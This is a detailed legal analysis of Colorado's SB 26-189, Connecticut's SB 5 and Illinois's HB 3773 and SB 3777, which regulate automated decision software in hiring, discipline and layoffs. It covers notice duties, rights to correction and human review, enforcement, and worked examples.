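The law excludes calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. It also excludes tools that a person uses only to summarize or organize information for human review. This exclusion leaves a significant gap. An employer can have a language model summarize each of 200 résumés in a paragraph without telling the applicants, even though someone could miss out on the job because a summary left out their nursing license.

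A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. But a manager who asks ChatGPT whom to lay off presumably intends to use the answer, so the employer would probably have to notify the affected workers, even if the chatbot's maker had no duties under the law.

The law applies to decisions about access to employment, selection and pay, so it covers hiring, promotion and dismissal. Like California's SB 947, it does not protect genuine independent contractors. It exempts routine scheduling unless it materially influences something like pay. Software that moves a shift from Tuesday to Wednesday is therefore exempt, but if software halves an employee's hours, she could argue that the law applies. The law also exempts advertising, so it probably doesn't cover targeted job ads, though California's civil rights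 rules do.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the law covers employers of any size, including nonprofits. Hospitals and insurers are exempt for much of their regular business but not for decisions about their own staff.

### How much influence is enough

The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This threshold is much lower than the one in SB 947, which requires primary reliance. If an employer gives interviews 80 percent of the weight in a hiring decision and an automated test 20 percent, the test is clearly more than negligible.

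It is harder to tell whether the test affected the outcome for an applicant who also interviewed badly. The attorney general's office has been writing regulations on this question. In its August draft, the office asked the public to choose between two standards for judging influence, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains.

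An interim draft of the rules followed on October 6. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections. Under the draft, the state would presume that the software mattered to the decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output. The employer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed other substantial information.

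Crenshaw argues that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because it would apply even when a recruiter independently agrees with the software. Some employers would have to defend decisions that the software didn't affect. But the employer has the records and can question the recruiter, while the state would otherwise have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. California's SB 947 similarly shifts the burden of proof to employers.

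The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wants a higher threshold, closer to the one in California's privacy rules. That threshold would exempt employers whose recruiters properly analyze each score, so many applicants would never learn that they had been scored.

### Notice, correction and human review

Employers must give notice before software influences a decision, but a prominent public notice is enough. A link beside an online job application would probably satisfy this. If the decision goes against the person, the employer has 30 days to provide:

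- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- instructions for finding out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correction and human review

Unlike the 2024 law, the statute doesn't require employers to give reasons for a decision. The attorney general's office has tried to restore that requirement through regulation. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make employers disclose the main reasons, any score behind the decision, and the data used to produce that score. In one example, a software developer learns that she missed a promotion because of six years of performance evaluations and her result on a coding test. An employer could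 argue in court that requiring these disclosures goes beyond the statute, which mentions only the software's role.

A person can correct factual errors in the data but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant could correct "two years of experience" to "five" but could not directly dispute a score of 58.

A person can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines more strictly than SB 947 defines corroboration. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider relevant primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output". But Colorado's review happens only on request and after the decision, while SB 947 requires corroboration before a firing.

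Colorado employers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would require an employer that refuses a review to prove, with specific evidence, that offering one would be unreasonable. The employer's size, the cost, and the harm to the person would all count. The draft would also protect reviewers from retaliation and bar them from using automated tools in the review.

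### Developers and enforcement

Developers must tell employers what their product is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its decisions. They must also report significant updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the product for important decisions. Developers must disclose known risks but don't have to test for bias, so a developer that never tests may have no known bias to disclose.

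Employers must keep compliance records for three years after a decision, and developers must keep theirs for three years after creating them. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado law, compared with $500 under SB 947. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before a lawsuit, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires on January 1, 2030.

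The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year to write regulations and enforce the law, which covers employers, schools, landlords and banks. The amount is based on adding 0.4 of a full-time position, or about two days of work a week.

SB 26-189 may help more with ordinary discrimination claims. Under the law, developers as well as employers may be liable for violating state discrimination law, with fault divided between them. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software as the developer intended. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs have to argue that the vendor acted as the employers' agent. SB 26-189 also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

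### The two laws compared

Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes the new law as "decidedly narrower". Its duties are narrower, but in some respects it covers more tools and employers.

| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a decision | Software that is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome |
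| Duty to guard against bias | Reasonable care by employers and developers | None, but discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management program | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | Not required |
| Report of discovered bias to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a public posting is enough |
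| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons, AI's role, types and sources of data | Software's role within 30 days, with details of the data on request |
| Correction of data | Yes | Yes, except opinions, predictions and scores |
| Human review | Appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Developer's duty to the employer | Documentation, including how it tested for bias | Documentation of uses, training data, limitations and instructions |
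| Employer's records | Impact assessments, for at least three years | Compliance records, for three years after a decision |
| Small employers | Most exempt from programs and assessments | No exemption |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Chance to fix violations | Defense for companies that found and fixed the problem and followed a recognized risk framework | 60 days after notice, until 2030 |

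### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies in April 2027 to be a dispatcher at a 30-employee trucking company in Pueblo. Software scores all 60 applicants, and the owner reads only the ten highest-scoring applications. The software misses a job on her résumé and credits her with two years of experience instead of five. It scores her 58 out of 100, which ranks her 24th, and the company rejects her on April 20.

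She may have seen a notice about the software beside the application form. Because the ranking determined which applications the owner read, it materially influenced the decision, and the company has until May 20 to send her the fuller disclosure. Under the statute alone, the company could limit the disclosure to the facts that software ranked the applicants and that she was not in the top ten. The August draft would also require the company to give her score and tell her that her experience was a main reason.

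She asks for her data the same day. The August draft gives the company 45 days to respond, until July 4. She notices the missing job and asks for a correction, which can take another 45 days, until August 18. By then, 120 days after the rejection, the company has probably hired someone else. The draft would suspend a decision during a correction "where possible", but it is unclear whether the company would have to keep the job open.

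She could save time by asking for a human review in May and pointing out her five years of experience. The company would have trouble arguing that reading one résumé is too burdensome. The draft requires, only when feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works for the person who did. Everyone at this company works for the owner, so the owner could probably do the review.

If the company ignores her, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over the missing notice or review. The software misreading her résumé is not enough on its own for a discrimination claim. The April court order may prevent the attorney general from investigating.

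### Reactions to the rewrite

The bill passed quickly and with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law omits the duty to prevent unintended bias that Governor Polis had criticized in 2024. It gives unions no formal role, doesn't require employers to notify them about software and, unlike SB 947, has no exemption for union contracts.

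Business groups got their main demand when legislators removed the duty of reasonable care, and have since focused on narrowing the regulations. CCIA said it fully supported the goals of consumer protection and transparency but warned that the law's broad wording could disrupt routine employment decisions. At an October 26 hearing, technology, banking and other groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

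One dispute is over whether employers must name the specific sources of a person's data, such as a particular data broker, or can just list categories. Crenshaw says tracing every source through several vendors may be impossible. This is a reasonable concern for a small employer that bought its software. But an applicant can't easily fix a mistake at its source if the company tells her only that the data came from "public records".

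The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two consumer groups reminded the state in July that existing laws still applied to companies that make or use these systems. After the October hearing, EPIC called the proposed regulations a positive step but warned that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The 2024 law required companies to watch for discriminatory outcomes, while the new one mostly requires them to explain individual decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the rewrite shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes, but that description doesn't fit the law's approach to bias.

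### Whether disclosure can replace a duty to prevent bias

The case against the rewrite is that individual disclosures may not reveal bias that is visible only across a group. The hypothetical hiring tool that rewarded unbroken work histories advanced 52 percent of men and 40 percent of women. A woman it rejected might learn that a gap in her work history counted against her, but the gap is real, so she has no error to correct. A human reviewer might advance her, but the tool would still have rejected 59 other women, and her notice wouldn't include the two rates. Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to assess the tool for discrimination every year.

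Supporters of disclosure can reply that discrimination is still illegal and that the new law makes it easier to challenge. Applicants learn that software influenced the decision and can find out who made the software. The developer may share the liability and can't use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the employer, so it has a reason to test its product. Applicants couldn't sue under the 2024 law either, and employers might have produced shallow assessments mainly to earn the presumption of reasonable care. Because that law never took effect, nobody knows how much bias it would have prevented.

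The reply is persuasive about errors in individual cases, but less so about bias across a group. To show disparate impact, the woman would need the tool's results for other applicants. SB 26-189 only requires employers to keep records that show compliance with the act, and those may not include these results. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep such data for four years. Colorado could have dropped the risk-management programs but still required employers to compare selection rates each year. That would have cost much less than the full 2024 law and would have detected the bias in this tool.

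### Regulations and litigation since May

The attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt final regulations on the disclosures and on correction and review. His office took informal comments until July 13 and published its first draft on August 11. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised draft by September 23, but the interim draft is dated October 6. After the October 26 hearing, the office had about two months to finish the regulations.

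The Chamber wants companies to have at least 12 months between the final regulations and the date they must comply. Crenshaw says the attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw fairly objects that this promise isn't binding, but the court order already gives companies some protection.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law. So far, the order blocks enforcement but does not change the start date, so employers must still comply from January 1. Davis Polk says the start date depends on the attorney general finishing the regulations, but the act contains no such condition.

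SB 26-189 weakens xAI's original case because it removed the duty that xAI claimed forced it to change its models. xAI can amend its complaint to argue that the required disclosures violate its freedom of speech. But xAI may first have to show that the law affects it, since a general chatbot can fall outside the act if its maker prohibits its use for employment decisions and doesn't market it for them.

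If Colorado adopts the regulations on January 1, xAI will have until January 29 to request an injunction, and the court may take months to rule. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general can never penalize an employer for violations that occur before the ruling or in the two weeks after it.

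## Connecticut SB 5: notice to applicants and workers

Starting October 1, 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants and employees in writing, before making a decision about them, when software will be a substantial factor in it. Since October 1, 2026, employers that report a mass layoff to the state have also had to disclose whether it is related to AI or another technological change.

Legislators named SB 5 the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, but the enacted text is titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Most of its 74 pages cover other subjects, such as companion chatbots and children's social media.

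The act requires employers to give "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) says companies must carry out risk assessments and set up governance programs, but the act's employment sections require neither. State agencies that buy AI technology, by contrast, must complete an impact assessment and post it online at least 60 days before using the technology.

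### Which tools and decisions the law covers

The act calls an ADS an "automated employment-related decision technology". Lawyers often shorten this to AEDT, which is confusing because New York City uses the same initials for the "automated employment decision tools" in its law. Connecticut's term covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Like Colorado's act, Connecticut's doesn't require the technology to use AI, although Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green Authors Article in Databird Business Journal* describes the term as covering "any AI-driven tool".

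A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about a person. Suppose a New Haven hospital receives 200 applications for a medical coder job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The ranking is a substantial factor because it eliminated the other 180 applicants. The program that then books the interviews is not, because it affects only when the hospital meets an applicant.

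The test is harder to apply when software supplies only part of a total score. Suppose the hospital instead awards up to 90 points for an interview and references and up to 10 for an automated typing test, and rejects anyone who scores below 75.

| | Interview and references | Possible total | Can the typing test change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 60 | 60–70 | No, she fails either way |
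| Second applicant | 70 | 70–80 | Yes |
| Third applicant | 80 | 80–90 | No, she passes either way |

Under a literal reading, the test is a substantial factor only for the second applicant. But the hospital must send the notice before it decides, when it may not yet know the other scores. The safe course is to notify everyone who takes the test.

This threshold is probably a little higher than Colorado's, which requires only that software be more than a negligible factor and affect the outcome. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* also describes the law as narrower than Colorado's. But Connecticut's law has no minimum number of employees, and an employer can't avoid it just by having a person make the final choice.

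The covered decisions include hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and selection for training. The act excludes minor changes to someone's tasks or hours, along with decisions made "with respect to" health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. Brody and Associates' *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* (2026) wrongly lists scheduling as a covered decision.

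The exclusion for productivity monitoring could be the law's largest gap. If a warehouse fires a packer because tracking software rated her too slow, the company could argue that it made the decision "with respect to" productivity monitoring and owed her no notice. She could answer that the exclusion only covers decisions about the monitoring itself, such as whether to make her wear a scanner. Her reading fits better with a law that expressly covers discharges. But the company's argument is serious, because the exclusion applies to "any such decision" and discharges are on the list that phrase refers to. If the company is right, workers like those at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse would get no notice.

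### What applies when

Summaries of the law give different dates, partly because each section has an effective date and some also contain later dates. The notice sections formally took effect on October 1, 2026, but they apply only to employers that deploy a tool on or after October 1, 2027.

| Date | What starts or ends |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | Layoff disclosure; rule that using software is no defense to a discrimination claim; whistleblower protection at some AI developers |
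| January 1, 2027 | Deadline for the largest of those developers to set up anonymous reporting |
| October 1, 2027 | Notices to applicants and employees; developers' duty to give employers information |
| December 31, 2027 | Last day for violations that the attorney general may give a company time to fix |

According to Epstein Becker Green, the provisions that let developers and employers divide duties by contract take effect in October 2026, a year before either has to give any notice. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, does not separate the notice duty from the layoff disclosure and reports only that the act went into effect in October. Sources also differ on when Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill, though none of the employment deadlines depends on that date. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives May 27, Holland & Knight's *Connecticut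 Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* gives May 29, and Giella gives June.

More importantly, it is unclear whether the law covers tools that employers already use. The act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, and Holland & Knight says the duties apply to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027. An employer that installed résumé software in 2025 could argue that it deployed the software before that date and never has to notify anyone.

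The wording of the notice rule favors applicants, though. It covers an employer that deploys a tool "to generate any output" for a decision about a particular employee or applicant, which suggests that each new use counts as a deployment. The employer's reading would also let companies avoid the law by buying software in September 2027. Employers would be unwise to rely on that reading. Legislators could remove the doubt by changing "deploys" to "uses".

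### What employers must tell people

The act requires two kinds of disclosure. One applies to tools meant to interact with people, such as a chatbot that interviews applicants. The employer must ensure that people know they are dealing with such a tool, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

The second is a written pre-use notice, which the employer must provide before it makes the decision. The notice has to cover:

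- the fact that the employer has deployed the technology
- the purpose of the tool and the nature of the decision
- the tool's trade name
- the categories of personal data that the tool will analyze, and how it will assess them
- the sources of the data
- contact details for the employer

The trade name may turn out to be the most useful item in the notice, because applicants can look up the product, and those rejected by several employers can find out whether those employers all used the same one. That kind of pattern led to *Mobley v. Workday*.

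In its notice for the medical coding job, the hospital could name the program it uses to rank applicants for interviews, explain that the program compares the work history and certificates on their résumés with the job's requirements, and refer questions to the personnel office. An applicant would learn that software will rank her, but not that the recruiter will read only 20 applications.

If the hospital rejects her, SB 5 requires nothing more of it. She has no right to her score, the reasons for the decision, a correction or a human review, so she will probably never know if the program overlooked her coding certificate.

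The act also sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision. The hospital could put the notice on the last page of its online form and let the software reject her a minute later. She can't opt out of the ranking. Early notice would still help some people. For example, an applicant with a disability could ask for a different test before taking the automated one.

The act doesn't make clear whether an employer must notify current employees before each decision or can send one notice that covers many. It requires the notice to describe "such employment-related decision", which suggests a separate notice for each decision. But it doesn't forbid a standing notice that names the tool and lists the decisions it affects. An employee who received a standing notice when hired may have forgotten it by the time software recommends disciplining her three years later.

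Employers can withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so and on what basis. Vendors are most likely to claim secrecy for how their tools assess personal data, which is also what an applicant would most want to know.

### What developers owe employers

A developer must give an employer all the information the employer needs to write these notices, but only if the product was marketed, configured, sold or licensed for use in employment decisions. As in Colorado, the maker of a general chatbot probably doesn't have to give this information to an employer whose manager asks the chatbot whom to promote. The employer still has to explain how the chatbot will assess employees' data, even though it may not be able to.

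The developer only has to provide the information an employer needs for the notices. An employer can write a notice without knowing how accurate a tool is or whether it selects fewer women than men, so the developer doesn't have to test for bias or share the results of any tests it runs.

A developer can also take over the employer's duties through a binding contract that specifies which duties it is assuming. The text then appears to release the employer from those duties, so if the developer fails to notify applicants, the attorney general would have to pursue the developer.

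### Discrimination claims

SB 5 also amends Connecticut's civil rights law so that an employer's use of this technology, whether the tool is old or new, is no defense to a discrimination complaint. Employers were already responsible for decisions they made with software, so the amendment mainly saves applicants from arguing that they are.

Connecticut's human rights commission or a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, much as California's civil rights rules allow. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, calls such testing a mitigating factor, but the act doesn't specify which side the evidence should help. Paul Hastings, another law firm, expects the evidence to matter mostly in disparate impact cases, where employers could use it to show that they tried to limit a tool's unequal effects.

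### Enforcement and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general can enforce the rules on notices and developers. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, but the act bars private lawsuits over it. An applicant who never got a notice can complain to the attorney general. To sue, she would need another claim, such as discrimination.

For violations through the end of 2027, the attorney general may, but doesn't have to, give a company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The notice duty starts on October 1, so this grace period covers only three months of notice violations. A missing notice also seems hard to fix. The hospital could start notifying new applicants, but it can't give someone advance notice of a rejection that has already happened.

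The act's whistleblower section does little for people who work with hiring software because it applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars these companies from having policies or contracts that punish employees for reporting suspected violations of law. Employees who manage the most serious risks get further protection when they report a danger of catastrophe, such as an AI model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let employees who manage these risks report anonymously.

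A recruiter who tells the attorney general that her hospital isn't sending notices would have to rely on Connecticut's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to a public body.

### How the bill passed

Senator James Maroney had been trying to pass a broad AI law since 2024. His first bill, like Colorado's 2024 law, would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Senate passed his bills in 2024 and 2025, but Governor Lamont opposed them and the House never voted on either.

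The House gave the 2026 bill final approval on May 1, sending it to Governor Lamont, according to Dechert's *Bipartisan Support For AI Regulation In Connecticut* (2026). Representative Roland Lemar said the bill was "about protecting people without stopping that innovation", in a news report carried by longform.social. Lamont now argued that states could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C., to do the right thing".

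The bill's content probably explains much of the change. Holland & Knight notes that it does not address "algorithmic discrimination", the term that caused much conflict in other states. Employers have to disclose their tools but don't have to monitor them for bias. Legislators also included measures that businesses could welcome, such as AI courses for small firms and a plan for a program that would let companies test new products under lighter regulation.

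The bill's statement of purpose included a ban on using AI to modify or impair a union contract or a union's role (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), but the enacted law has no such ban. The ban could have helped unions if, for example, an employer claimed that new software had made a contract's seniority rules obsolete.

The legislature's labor committee had its own bill, SB 435, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026). It defined the covered systems more broadly than SB 5, including processes that merely assist in a decision. The committee approved SB 435 on March 19, and it reached the Senate's calendar on April 2. Legislators chose the narrower definition when they passed SB 5.

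The final act also omits a "safe harbor" program that was in a committee version of SB 5. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of that version, companies that used AI could have joined the program and gained some protection under the state's privacy and trade practices laws if they followed its approved guidelines.

The Connecticut Business & Industry Association posted the Brody and Associates article for its members on May 28. The article explains how to comply and takes no position for the association.

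Both sides have another chance to change the law before the notices begin. The act created a working group to propose further AI legislation by February 1, 2027. Six of its 16 voting members represent industries that develop or use AI, or related industries. Two represent labor organizations and two represent small businesses.

### AI in layoff notices

Federal law requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. The Connecticut Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* explains which job losses count:

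- closing a site or operating unit, if at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs
- laying off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33 percent of the workforce at a site
- laying off 500 or more full-time workers at a site

An employer that files a WARN notice with the state must now disclose whether the layoffs "are related to" its use of AI or another technological change. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* describes this requirement more narrowly than the act does, as disclosing whether the layoffs are "the result of" the technology.

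Suppose an insurer closes an 80-person claims office in Hartford, mainly to save on rent, and gives the work to a smaller team that uses AI to sort claims. The insurer should answer yes because the layoffs are related to the technology, even if the technology didn't cause the closure. It might be able to answer no under California's SB 951, where the question is whether technology caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part".

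The disclosure has several weaknesses. If the same insurer replaced 100 of the 500 people at its headquarters with software, it might not have to file anything, because 100 is only 20 percent of the site's workforce. The act doesn't require employers to say how many jobs the technology affected, or to share their answer with the workers. It also sets no penalty for a false or missing answer, because the attorney general can treat violations of the notice sections, but not this one, as unfair trade practices.

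The question also groups AI with every other "technological change", a term the act doesn't define. An employer that bought a faster packing machine could have to give the same answer as one that replaced its call center with a chatbot. The Labor Commissioner decides what form the disclosure takes and could ask about AI separately.

### The first two months of disclosures

There appears to be no public count of the answers. The state has received at least one large layoff notice since the rule took effect. Larkin (2026), in *Cannondale to close HQ in Wilton, lay off 143*, reports that the bicycle maker's Dutch parent company told the Department of Labor in October that it would close its US headquarters over the next year. WLAD's *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts* attributes the closure to a global restructuring and a move to the West Coast, and reports that S&S Worldwide,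 an arts and crafts supplier, is cutting 70 jobs in Colchester because of "business circumstances".

Neither explanation mentions AI, but that doesn't show how either company would answer the state's question. Cannondale's reasons make a technological cause seem unlikely, but "business circumstances" is too vague to rule one out.

New York's experience suggests that few employers will disclose that AI was involved. Giella reports that no employer there cited AI in a layoff notice in the year after the state began asking about it. Nationwide, however, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The difference may partly reflect where those jobs were and layoffs too small to require a notice, but a total of zero in a state as large as New York makes it likely that some employers are leaving AI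 out of their official notices.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blamed a lack of clear guidance about what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. Connecticut has made an answer mandatory, since its act uses the words "shall disclose", but it has not explained what "related to" means. By January 1, 2027, a research institute at the University of Connecticut must recommend ways to track AI layoffs. The state will have only three months of answers for it to examine by then.

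## Illinois: the ban on discriminatory AI, the paused notice rules and the 2026 bias bill

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended it. The ban comes from HB 3773, a 2024 law that also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI. The Illinois Department of Human Rights published draft rules on those notices in May 2026, then paused them less than three weeks later. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a separate bill, SB 3777, against employment practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect, whether or not they involve AI.

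| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HB 3773 (Public Act 103-0804) | Discriminatory AI; notice that an employer uses AI | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Draft notice rules | Content and timing of the notice | Paused on June 2, 2026 |
| SB 3777 (Public Act 104-0744) | Any employment practice with an unjustified discriminatory effect | Signed July 31, 2026; probably takes effect June 1, 2027 |

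Even specialists confuse the three measures. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) calls the draft rules amendments to the 2024 act, although they would have changed only the department's regulations. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, says in one passage that the act's AI amendment is "temporarily on hold", although only the rules are paused.

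### What HB 3773 prohibits

HB 3773 amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights law. Its text, in AGORA's *Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2024), defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and includes generative AI. A program that learned from past employees' records to predict which applicants will stay clearly qualifies. A fixed points formula probably doesn't, because a person wrote the rule and the software doesn't infer anything. Amazon's count of "time off task" might fall outside the definition for the same reason.

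The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, contract renewal, selection for training, discipline, discharge, tenure and the terms of employment. It sets no minimum for how much the AI must influence a decision. A manager who asks a chatbot to draft a job advertisement is arguably using AI for recruitment, so the employer may have to give notice. Any business with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the current or previous year has to comply, as do public bodies. Independent contractors probably have no protection, since they are "nonemployees" under the Human Rights Act's harassment rules.

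The ban probably protects job applicants, because it covers recruitment and hiring, which happen before anyone becomes an employee. An employer could still argue that a rejected applicant has no claim. The same sentence refers to AI that subjects "employees" to discrimination, and the act's definition of that word includes apprenticeship applicants but doesn't mention applicants for ordinary jobs.

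Employers also may not use ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". Many Chicago neighborhoods are mostly Black, mostly white or mostly Latino, so a tool that favors certain ZIP codes can sort applicants by race without any data on race. For example, a downtown hotel's software might rank nearby applicants higher because they are less likely to be late. The hotel could say it uses ZIP codes as a proxy for commuting time, not race, and it is unclear whether the ZIP code ban requires intent. If the ranking excluded more Black applicants, the hotel could still be liable under the ban on discriminatory effects.

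Read literally, the ZIP code clause could also hinder bias testing, much like California's ban on inferring protected status. An employer that used ZIP codes to help estimate applicants' race would be treating them as a proxy for race, and the clause has no exception for testing. The employer's best defense would be that it used the estimates to check its hiring for bias, not to choose whom to hire.

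### Whether an employer can justify a biased tool

Unlike Title VII, HB 3773's AI clause contains no defense for practices that are job-related and necessary. A rejected applicant could therefore argue that a discriminatory effect alone is enough to violate the clause.

Employers have the better argument, at least in extreme cases. A trucking company's AI résumé screener might reject anyone without a commercial driver's license. Fewer women than men hold one, so without a defense the company would be liable for insisting on a license the law requires. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "discrimination" to mean an unjustified difference.

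SB 3777 makes the question harder because it adds an express defense for criteria used in employment decisions but leaves the AI clause unchanged. The addition suggests that legislators accept such defenses in general, but an applicant could argue that they deliberately left the AI clause as it was when they passed the bill.

### Remedies and lawsuits

A worker must first file a charge with the Department of Human Rights, but can later leave the agency's process and sue in state court. According to Byte Back, an administrative law judge can recommend damages, back pay, reinstatement and attorney's fees. The judge can also impose a civil penalty, payable to the state, of $16,000 for a first violation, $42,500 for a second within five years and $70,000 for any further one within seven years. If the same manager is responsible each time, the higher amounts apply however long ago the earlier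 violations were. HB 3773 contains no penalties and relies on remedies elsewhere in the Human Rights Act.

Failing to notify an employee about AI is also a civil rights violation, so an employee can in principle sue over a missing notice. Colorado and Connecticut leave such suits to their attorneys general. The right to sue may have little practical value, since someone who was treated fairly but not notified will struggle to show a loss. But Illinois employers get no grace period for AI notices, whereas they may get 30 days to correct a failure to post the general notice of workers' rights.

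### The draft notice rules

HB 3773 requires employers to give notice that they are using AI for the covered decisions. It directs the department to write rules on when employers must give notice, how soon they must give it and by what means.

The department had a draft shortly before the law took effect. That version required notice when AI was used "to influence or facilitate" decisions such as hiring and promotion, according to LexBlog. The formal proposal, Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), followed on May 15, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reported that it covered job applicants as well as employees, which would have resolved the doubt in the statute. Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026) lists what the notice had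 to disclose:

- the system's developer, product name and vendor
- the employment decision it influences
- its purpose and the categories of data it collects
- the types of jobs it will be used for
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation

The last item could have been the most useful, because someone like the California applicant with a hand tremor would have learned from it that he could ask for an accommodation, such as a different test.

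Employers would have had to notify employees within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated system. An employer could have used the system to help discipline someone in the first week and sent the notice afterward, unless another part of the rules required earlier notice.

Businesses objected to the rules before they were formally proposed. At a meeting on the earlier draft, Noah Finley, Illinois director of the National Federation of Independent Business, said the rules would impose unreasonable burdens on small firms. The federation objected to both the notice and record-keeping requirements. The law firm Burke Warren called the published version "rather onerous".

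The objection has some merit because the law covers even businesses with only one employee. But most of the six items could fit on a single page from the vendor. The record-keeping was probably the greater burden, and the department could have reduced it for small employers without weakening the notice. NFIB also misdescribed the law when it said that notice is required when employers use AI "for the purpose of discrimination", because employers must give notice even if their AI treats everyone fairly.

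On June 2, the department postponed the rules and the June 10 public hearing. It said it needed "to allow for continued collaboration with other state agencies" (quoted in Ogletree Deakins, 2026). It did not name the agencies or give a new timetable. It also did not mention the business objections, so it is unclear whether those objections contributed to the postponement.

Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that employers must still comply with HB 3773 during the pause, although it is uncertain what counts as adequate notice. A single sentence in the staff handbook might satisfy the statute for current employees, but applicants would not see it. Byte Back advises employers to put the notice in the handbook, in a conspicuous place at work, on the company's intranet or website, and in job postings. The statute mentions none of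 these places for AI notices, but an employer that follows this advice and includes the six items from the draft rules should be fairly safe.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

SB 3777 responds to a change at the federal level. Disparate impact has been part of federal employment law since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, when the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests. The requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones and had little to do with the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

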